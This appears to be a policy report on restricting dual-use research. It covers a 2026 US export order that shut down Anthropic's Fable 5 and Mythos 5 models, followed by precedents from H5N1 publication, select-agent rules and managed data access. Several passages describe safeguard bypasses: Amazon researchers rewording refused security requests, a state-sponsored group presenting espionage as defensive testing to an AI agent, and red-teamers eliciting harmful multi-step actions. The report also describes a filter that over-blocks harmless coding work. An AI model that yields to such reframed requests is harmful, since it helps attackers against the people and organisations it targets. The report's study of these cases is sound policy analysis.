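A British student, Grant Willcox, removed working exploits from his dissertation in 2015, citing both the control and his university's ethics rules. The control exempted publication, so it probably did not require him to do this. Nobody seems to have counted how many other researchers held back a report or a paper, and two cases cannot show whether this was common.

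In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted two activities from the controls on technology: discussing a flaw with whoever was responsible for fixing it, and exchanging information needed to deal with an attack. The governments had never meant to control this work, but correcting the international wording took four years. The United States brought its own version of the control into force only in March 2022, with these exemptions included.

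### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to selected members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend software.

Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable to do some security work that its safeguards normally blocked. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told three senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about it, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*.

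Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether abroad, in the United States or on its own staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter.

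Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Americans lost access too, although the order did not apply to them. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Open to the public | Open to selected Glasswing partners |
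| 12–26 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26–30 June | Off for all customers | Returning to more than 100 approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | Open to the public again, with a stricter filter | Open to approved US organisations |

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) gives the number of approved institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

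On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, but foreign organisations did not immediately regain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other American and international partners.

### The is-informed letter and its legal grounds

The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS does not have to publish it or invite comments. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The public could not read this order until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

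Lutnick relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked him whether he had followed the act's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

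He also cited a regulation that allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the order applied to all foreigners, and the firm knows of no precedent for using the regulation that broadly.

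The most important legal step for external researchers was to treat remote use of a model as an export. Fable users send it text and get text back, but they don't receive the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters thought BIS lacked this power.

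The government could argue that a model's answers give away part of the model, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule, which treats some disclosures to foreigners inside the country as exports, covers source code but not compiled programs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program. If sharing a compiled program is not an export despite that risk, it is hard to see why sharing a model's answers should be one just because a rival could use them to copy the model.

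Another theory is that some of the answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks this might apply to an answer that helps someone build or use a cyberattack tool. This theory is more plausible than treating all use as an export, but it would justify a much narrower order than Lutnick's, which also stopped foreigners from asking for help with an essay.

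On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, but the withdrawal did not settle whether remote use is an export. If it is, any foreign researcher who tests a closed American model through an ordinary account could suddenly lose access.

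### The government's case and the open letter

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that only the safeguards separated a consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

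*Sovereign by necessity?* describes a real attack behind this worry. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used an earlier Anthropic coding agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The group got the agent to do an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work by presenting it as defensive testing. The attack succeeded against only a few targets, but it shows that a request can look defensive and still help an attacker.

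Security experts argued the opposite in an open letter on 14 June. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised it, and nearly 150 people eventually signed. They argued that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order would hurt defenders while attackers used something else. SC Media reports that Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, thought the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway.

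Anthropic's later tests support the signatories' view of what Amazon had found. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. All eight could produce the one exploit demonstration that Amazon had obtained from Fable. If these results are right, the order did not keep that ability from anyone, including people in China.

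They don't show what a more determined attacker could have got out of Fable. Xander Davies, who leads red-teaming at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote on 9 June that he and a colleague had got malicious answers from Fable within a few hours. After two more days they could sometimes make it take several harmful steps in a row, according to The Stack. These results support the government's concern better than Amazon's report does, although nobody has confirmed that they influenced the order. Anthropic replied to such concerns that no tester had found a bypass that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks, and that it monitored use to catch attacks that got through.

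The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. An official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable beforehand, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence of the bypass. Without the correspondence, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request or never received a clear one.

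### A report that almost nobody could read

Amazon did not publish its report. Anthropic sent Moussouris a copy, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had seen it. According to her, the researchers gave the models some code with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers got similar help by rewording the request and doing several steps by hand.

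She describes the result as scripts for testing whether a repair works, and considers the exercise ordinary defensive work. But Anthropic says that in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the obvious way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent. Readers of the report could have judged for themselves whether they were.

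Moussouris was well qualified to review the report and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But the company with the most to lose had chosen her, and it could have withheld the report if it had been more damaging. Reviewing the report also exposed her to personal attacks. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the administration was portraying the security researcher Anthropic had brought in as a "radical Democrat".

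Publication let outsiders compare the evidence for another claim about Fable with Anthropic's reply. A researcher posted examples of what he said was a successful bypass. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable had not produced some of the examples and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

Publishing Amazon's report would have let any researcher repeat the test on Kimi K2.7 and check Anthropic's main argument. It might also have helped attackers while the bypass still worked. That objection became much weaker at the end of June, when Anthropic introduced a filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

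### What the order does to reporting

A researcher who reports a bypass normally expects the developer to fix it. In June, a report led to everyone losing access to the model, including other researchers. Someone who wants a flaw fixed might now hesitate to report it, while someone who works for a competitor might be more eager to. Amazon's position was more complicated because it both invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos says he sees nothing wrong with Amazon's research, since a company that hosts a model shares responsibility for its safety.

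He objects instead to the lack of a written standard. When regulators ground an aircraft, the manufacturer knows which rule it has broken and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again. Anthropic did not know what would satisfy the government. An outside researcher could not know either, so she could not predict whether reporting a small weakness would lead to a small repair or a worldwide shutdown.

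Developers might respond by admitting fewer testers or by demanding more control over what testers publish. There is no evidence yet that any company has done so because of the order. Anthropic opened a programme through which researchers can report bypasses of Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks, and announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant bypasses, so researchers who report one to Anthropic should expect US officials to hear about it.

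The company is drafting a common scale for such reports with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a bypass on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

The Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion if eight other models can do the same thing. It would probably also score low on the second, because it unlocked a narrow kind of help. A scale like this could have given the government a reason to wait.

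The last criterion could discourage publication, though. A technique becomes easier to find once someone publishes it, so a researcher would raise the severity of her own finding by writing a paper about it. The criterion makes sense for deciding how urgently to repair a safeguard, but it would be a bad rule for deciding whether to withdraw a model, because researchers would have to keep quiet to protect their access.

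The clearest lasting effect is that Fable's new filter more often blocks harmless requests during routine coding, as Anthropic acknowledges. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues, without measuring the delay, that this slows down the organisations that most need help, since few of them will qualify for Mythos.

The filter also complicates experiments. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 200 questions about insecure code and the filter diverts 50 of them. She can discard the older model's answers, but the remaining 150 are for the questions the filter rated safest, so they may give a misleading picture of Fable.

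### Researchers who are foreign nationals

The order applied to everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. That included Anthropic's foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Rozenshtein warned that even a narrower control on the weights could exclude some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

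The ban also excluded the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, pointed out that while the ban lasted, the British testers could not help Anthropic fix the weaknesses that worried the US government. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered cyber defenders from allied countries.

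The exemption of 26 June depended on a person's employer. A French security researcher could use Mythos 5 again if she worked at an approved American company, but not if she worked at an unapproved university. In practice, her American colleagues at that university could not use it either, because Anthropic was restoring access only for approved organisations.

The Wassenaar exemption of 2017 describes an activity rather than listing organisations, so anyone who does that activity can qualify. A list is easier to enforce and quicker to write (it took two weeks instead of four years), but it favours large institutions that officials already know. An independent researcher on a short fellowship would have little chance of getting onto it, however useful her work was.

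No study seems to have measured the order's effect on AI safety researchers. They lost access to both models, and the shutdown lasted more than twice as long as the week or less that outside evaluators had with some earlier Claude models. Any evaluation of the two models planned for those days would have been impossible. Researchers who could use an older or open-weight model could continue working, and most interpretability work would have been unaffected because outsiders never had Fable's weights. The order could plausibly lead to fewer reports of flaws and less cooperation with foreign testers, but this is so far only an inference.

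Later events are suggestive but ambiguous. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, without any export order. In September Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before its release but gave similar American organisations access. This was the first time it had left the institute out of such testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic gave no public reason, and nobody has shown a link to the June order. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, so not all American companies had stopped sharing unreleased models with it.

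## What dual-use biology tried: redaction, licences and managed access

Biologists have argued about dual-use research, whose results could help both doctors and attackers, for longer than AI researchers have. Since 2011, governments and journals have tried cutting details out of papers, requiring an export licence for a manuscript, refusing to fund certain experiments, and sharing sensitive data only with people a committee has approved. Some of these measures restricted information about a pathogen, while others restricted the pathogen itself. This difference matters for AI because an auditor often needs the model rather than a description of it.

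### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found evidence that it could. Each made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. That October, Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

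The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. Its advisers on dual-use research, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), reviewed the papers and in December recommended publishing the general findings without the details needed to recreate the viruses. The board could not enforce this, but NIH agreed and both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

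The recommendation lasted just over three months. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February a panel convened by the World Health Organization supported publishing both papers in full, as MDedge reported. Both groups revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March.

This time the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority explained that neither revised paper seemed to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Health officials could also use the mutations to recognise dangerous strains in birds, and other countries might stop cooperating if the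 United States appeared to be hiding useful information.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would still help someone misuse the work in the near term. They were less worried about Kawaoka's, because he had used a less virulent virus. They also doubted the benefits, since natural viruses might evolve differently and surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread.

Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he thought the board had come to understand the studies' public-health value better. He may be right, but the members had also received unpublished data and a classified security briefing, so outsiders could check only part of their reasoning.

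The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, seven to eight months after submission. Ordinary peer review would have taken some of that time anyway.

### Why redaction failed

Redaction meant publishing a paper without its sensitive details and sending those details to the scientists and health officials who could use them, but nobody had built a system for sending them. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, check their identities, send them the details securely and stop them from sharing them further. The board noted that many of the obstacles were legal, and even the six dissenters agreed that the government urgently needed such a system.

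Scientists in countries such as Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam, where the virus was circulating in poultry, had among the strongest claims to the details. Indonesia had already stopped sharing virus samples for a time in 2007, because it thought rich countries were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Giving an American agency the power to approve Indonesian scientists' access would not have eased that distrust.

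Details that the researchers withheld at the government's request would also no longer clearly fall under American export law's exclusions for published information and fundamental research, so sending them to a foreign laboratory might have required a licence. And the results were no longer fully secret, because Fouchier had described them at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before he submitted the paper.

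The board concluded from this that reviewers should look for dual-use problems early in a project instead of waiting for a finished manuscript. American policy has mostly followed that advice since. The government's first general policy on dual-use biology came out on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review.

### The Dutch export licence

Dutch officials also decided that Fouchier needed an export licence to send the revised manuscript to *Science* in Washington. European export rules cover dangerous pathogens, including highly pathogenic bird flu, and the technology for producing them, and the officials counted the manuscript as such technology. Fouchier disagreed, but he could have faced up to six years in prison for sending it without a licence, so he applied under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012.

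Erasmus Medical Center went to court to argue that Ron Fouchier had never needed an export licence to publish his H5N1 research. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The judges thought that making the virus spread through the air was a practical goal, so the European exemption for basic scientific research did not apply. The exemption for public information did not apply either, because the manuscript was not yet public.

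In 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a scientist needs a licence to submit a paper. The licence requirement delayed one paper slightly and led to no punishment, but it left European researchers with an unresolved legal risk. An American who emails a similar draft to a journal for publication has much clearer protection.

The Dutch reasoning would affect AI safety papers only if governments added the papers' methods to the control list. Researchers whose work has an obvious use could then be worse off than those doing purely theoretical research, even though governments presumably want useful research.

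### What stricter possession rules did to anthrax and Ebola research

The H5N1 dispute was about information, but the United States has also restricted who may hold dangerous organisms, which it calls select agents. Congress ordered a list of them in 1996, along with rules for transferring them between laboratories. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress passed two stricter laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people from possessing the agents, including citizens of countries that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 added registration and security checks.

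Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act*, looked for signs of damage in the published literature on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that was not a select agent, for comparison. One of their measures was the number of papers published for each million dollars of US research funding. *Pathogen Security* gives the figures for all three organisms, from which the last column follows:

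| Organism | Papers per $1 million before the laws | Papers per $1 million after | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told The Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that the cost per paper had risen about fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola. *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, although no new rules applied to that research. Dividing by that increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. But Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* describes the *Klebsiella* figure as unchanged, which would make the adjustment unnecessary.

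Even the adjusted figures do not show how much of the increase the laws caused, because the government greatly increased its spending on biodefence at the same time. Some of that money paid for secure laboratories and equipment, which count as spending immediately but yield no papers until they are in use. New researchers also need time to learn the subject, and some projects aim to produce a vaccine rather than a paper. Comparing anthrax research with *Klebsiella* research cannot separate the effect of the laws from that of the funding, because *Klebsiella* research had neither the new rules nor the sudden increase in funding. Separating them would require a comparison with research on an organism that received the extra funding but was not subject to the rules.

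By most other measures the field was healthier after 2002. Dias and colleagues found more papers, authors and newcomers for both organisms, and more collaboration between institutions. Research did not concentrate in a few institutions that controlled access, although they had expected it to. However, authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*.

American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues but fewer anthrax papers. The anthrax decline occurred only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The possession rules did not directly restrict most of that work. Scientists may have avoided foreign partners even when the law allowed them, but the study could not establish their motives.

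The results are still the best numerical evidence from biology about restricting an object researchers need. They suggest that a field can grow under strict rules if the government pays for the extra work. Nobody has promised AI safety researchers anything like the biodefence budget, so similar rules on holding model weights might shrink their field instead.

### From a funding pause to a funding ban

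The US government has controlled dual-use biology mostly through research grants, because it can decline to fund an experiment without forbidding anyone to publish.

| Date | Measure | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | First general dual-use policy | Agencies began reviewing funded work on 15 pathogens and toxins |
| October 2014 | Pause in funding for some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS | 21 projects stopped, of which 10 later received exemptions |
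| December 2017 | End of the pause | A health department committee could approve risky projects with safeguards |
| May 2024 | Broader policy covering more pathogens | Universities had a year to prepare for it |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Agencies suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" |
| July 2026 | Current policy | Ban on funding seven kinds of outcome |

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties, such as the ability to infect another species. The 2014 pause, which lasted three years, followed accidents at federal laboratories, so officials were worried about leaks as well as misuse. In 2019 *Science* revealed that the committee set up after the pause had approved new H5N1 experiments in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. The government had not published the reasons, so critics could not tell how the reviewers had weighed the risks.

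President Trump signed the 2025 order on 5 May, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. He gave officials 120 days to replace that policy, but they took more than 14 months. The White House science office approved the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July.

The new policy covers all biological agents rather than a list of pathogens. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, or is substantially likely to reach, one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct agent. Both H5N1 studies would probably fall under the ban. A researcher whose project might produce such an outcome has to submit a risk assessment, and a single national review body then has about 90 days to advise the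 funding agency.

In 2017, reviewers could approve a dangerous experiment if it had good safeguards, whereas now they check that a project will avoid the banned outcomes altogether. But according to a footnote, the benefits of vaccines and treatments should be weighed against the harm, so it is unclear how absolute the ban is.

Scientists disagree about whether the new US policy on risky pathogen research is too strict, but many dislike its wording. Even some who favour tighter regulation fear it will make the rules more complicated, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them is the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, believes it is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. Both spoke in a feature that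 虎嗅网 published in Chinese as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

The same feature reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which is an odd disease to make up so much of a list of pandemic risks, since it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

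Researchers who get a banned result unexpectedly must also recognise it, stop work at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they and their university can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. A similar rule for AI would be hard on researchers who discover a new kind of failure, because they might not know at first what they had found. Emergent misalignment, for example, surprised the people who discovered it.

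The policy does much less about publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for risky papers, and a project's safety plan may require the researchers to warn a journal before submitting. Universities must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security, a requirement vague enough to concern cautious lawyers.

Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves foreign organisations or people on a government list. A biologist may therefore use AI to design a new organism, but making it in a laboratory could bring the project under the ban. The exemption makes sense as long as laboratory work remains difficult. An interagency group will monitor work that combines AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

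The policy is only partly in force as of December 2026. The review body was due by 18 October. Guidance from the agencies was due by 17 November under one passage and by 16 January 2027 under another. It is unclear whether the agencies met the first two dates. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body exist. The ban does not cover privately funded research, although universities that take federal life-science money must report any such work they know of. The government would need a new law to stop such work everywhere.

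### A case in which vetted researchers can get the data

In October 2025 *Science* published a study that used something close to the system the NSABB had asked for in 2012. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for sequences from known toxins and pathogens. The study's researchers, at Microsoft and elsewhere, found that AI tools could redesign some dangerous proteins so that the screening software no longer recognised them. They did this on computers, without making the proteins.

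According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the research team spent 10 months working confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others on ways to test and repair the software. It published only after the companies had widely adopted the improvements. Security researchers handle software flaws in much the same way.

The paper describes the general method and results, but the more dangerous data and code are not public. A researcher who wants them applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, and explains who she is, where she works and what she wants to do with them. A committee of biosecurity experts decides. The material is divided into several tiers, so she might get a dataset without the software that produced it. She must also sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms.

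Unlike many secrecy rules, the scheme allows IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous, and allows another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid for an endowment intended to fund the scheme permanently. Its account of the scheme omits the size of the endowment, the number of applicants and the names of anyone the committee has admitted.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives some indirect evidence about the costs of managed access. It describes two organisations with very similar tools and datasets. One, an unnamed small international organisation, had already spent staff time on planning and expected to spend more on checking each applicant. The organisation also expected legal fees for data agreements and advice on export controls. The other, an American national laboratory, had no such difficulties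 because it already employed lawyers and people who vet visitors.

The scheme has succeeded in getting a paper with restricted data into a leading journal and in letting companies repair their software before the details could spread. It is too early to say whether it allows outside groups to replicate the results, because none seems to have published a check using the restricted data. A critic who found a mistake might also have trouble explaining it publicly without breaking the non-disclosure agreement.

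The H5N1 researchers could not easily have done the same. Their papers were already finished, no organisation was ready to handle requests, and nobody could have made people immune to the virus in 10 months. The Microsoft team also chose its own restrictions and had a rich employer to pay for them. An academic group with a sensitive result and no spare money would still be in roughly Fouchier's position.

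### Tiered access to biological data and models

Biologists already use milder versions of managed access. Users of the flu database GISAID have to register and agree to its terms, while researchers who want human genome data often have to meet much stricter conditions. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, through an online service, but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Companies often set such limits for commercial as well as safety reasons.

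Carter and Butchello propose extending this approach to all biological AI tools. Anyone could download the least risky tools, while users of more dangerous ones would have to show a legitimate purpose. Developers could apply looser checks to people who used a tool through an online service, because they could monitor that use. The proposal treats code, training data and weights separately. For instance, publishing the code and withholding the data might be enough if nobody else could get similar data.

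*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this with a proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues in *Science* to sort biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels". The proposal would control the data that would enable a model to design dangerous pathogens and leave most other data open. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which published Carter and Butchello's framework, considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens alone would be enough.

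Delay could do serious harm in an emergency, a concern that *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises about the early days of the pandemic. Chinese scientists made the genome of the new coronavirus public on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its partners at NIH settled the design of their vaccine two days later. If a committee had taken a week to approve their access to the genome, this would have taken nine days instead of two. An exemption for outbreaks could solve the problem if someone had the authority to invoke it immediately.

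Vetting can also exclude legitimate scientists. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their own staff, as banks check their customers. This is cheap and probably catches most impostors, but a capable scientist without an institution would have nobody to vouch for her. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests would lose them funding or make them targets of intimidation. Both problems would affect independent AI safety researchers, some of whom study the failures of companies they hope to work for.

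### Recipes, organisms and weights

Fouchier's paper only described a pathogen, so anyone who wanted to misuse the paper would still have needed a laboratory, the right materials and a lot of skill. Restricting the paper could add to these barriers, but they would exist without the restriction. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, however, has the working model itself. This is a good argument for being more careful with dangerous weights than with dangerous papers.

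The same difference makes restrictions on weights more damaging to research. A health official in Vietnam needed only a short list of the mutations in Fouchier's virus, not the virus itself, to look for them in chickens. A working system could have sent that list to a few hundred people. An interpretability researcher has to record a model's activations herself, so she needs the weights and cannot work from a list of someone else's findings.

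The risk of a leak also depends on how many people need the object. Suppose each person who receives a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). With 2,500 recipients, roughly the number of full-time external AI safety researchers and people on fellowships combined, it is about 92%. Vetting 2,500 people would be easier than preventing leaks. At 10 hours each, it would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 full-time staff for a year, which a large AI company could easily afford and a small non-profit could not. Structured access would reduce the risk of leaks but make researchers depend on the developer again.

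The rules on select agents are a closer precedent for limits on model weights than the H5N1 dispute is, because anthrax researchers, like researchers who study weights, needed the object itself. They could continue only by registering, passing security checks and working in approved places. Some of the extra cost came from handling live bacteria safely, which has no equivalent for a file. But weights are much easier to copy and distribute than bacteria, so a rule that works tolerably for anthrax might have to be stricter for weights.

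Managed access on the IBBIS model suits a smaller part of AI research, where the dangerous material is a detail that few people need, such as test questions about biological weapons or working attacks on a model's safeguards. Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 would have been a good candidate. An independent committee could have given it to a dozen experts, instead of leaving Anthropic to choose one.

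## Measured effects of secrecy and lost access on later research

The anthrax and Ebola figures do not separate the effect of stricter rules from that of the sudden rise in funding. Economists have found better comparisons in four other cases. Scientists gained access to materials they needed in two cases, a government made inventions secret in the third, and a war stopped scientists from reading one another's work in the fourth.

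### How difference-in-differences works

All four studies use a version of difference-in-differences. This method compares how much an outcome changed after an event with the change over the same period in a similar group that the event did not affect.

Suppose a company lifts its restrictions on some laboratory mice in 1999, while other mice have always been freely available. This invented table counts the papers that cite each group:

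| Mice | Citations in 1998 | Citations in 2002 | 2002 as a share of 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted until 1999 | 50 | 52 | 104% |
| Always available | 100 | 80 | 80% |

Lifting the restrictions increased citations to the restricted mice by an estimated 30%. Those citations rose only from 50 to 52 in 2002, but citations to the other mice fell by 20%, perhaps because scientists lose interest in older mice. If citations to the restricted mice had also fallen by 20%, there would have been 40 in 2002. The simplest version of this method subtracts one group's change in citations from the other's, but comparing percentage changes works better when the groups start at very different levels.

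The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the event. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups changed at the same rate beforehand. If the restricted mice were already catching up before 1999, some of the 30% would have happened anyway.

### Mice that became easier to use

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) describes a real case that resembles the invented example. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering mice. Oncomice carry added genes that make them prone to cancer, while Cre-lox mice let researchers turn off a gene in a particular tissue or organ. Very few institutions signed DuPont's licence, which required annual progress reports, limited informal exchanges between laboratories and gave the company a share of the revenue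 from any resulting product.

In July 1998 and July 1999, NIH negotiated agreements that gave academics a free and much simpler licence. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit that breeds research mice, would distribute the licensed mice.

Murray and colleagues counted citations up to 2006 to the papers that first described 2,171 kinds of mice. The agreements covered 130 of these kinds. Most of the rest were "knock-out" mice, which lack a particular gene. The University of Utah had a patent on the method for making knock-out mice but never enforced it, so access to these mice did not change.

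Allowing two years for the agreements to affect publications, citations to the newly available mice rose by 30% relative to the others. The increase was 22% over the next three years and 43% after that. Much of it came from people who had not cited the mouse before:

| Feature of the citing papers | Change where it was new to that mouse | Change where it was not new |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% |
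| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |
| Topic keywords | +26% | −7% |

In the last column, only the figure for journals is clearly different from zero. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) suggests a reason. A laboratory that already has the mice can continue working in its speciality, but a newcomer with an unusual idea will not pay a high price for an experiment that may produce nothing useful.

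The two agreements had different effects. Cre-lox mice were hard to get before 1998. Once they were available, their citations in basic-research journals rose by 120%, with no change in applied journals. The Jackson Laboratory had already been distributing oncomice without DuPont's permission, so the oncomouse agreement mainly removed the risk of a lawsuit and DuPont's claim on future products. Citations to oncomice rose by 57% in applied journals but did not change significantly in basic-research journals.

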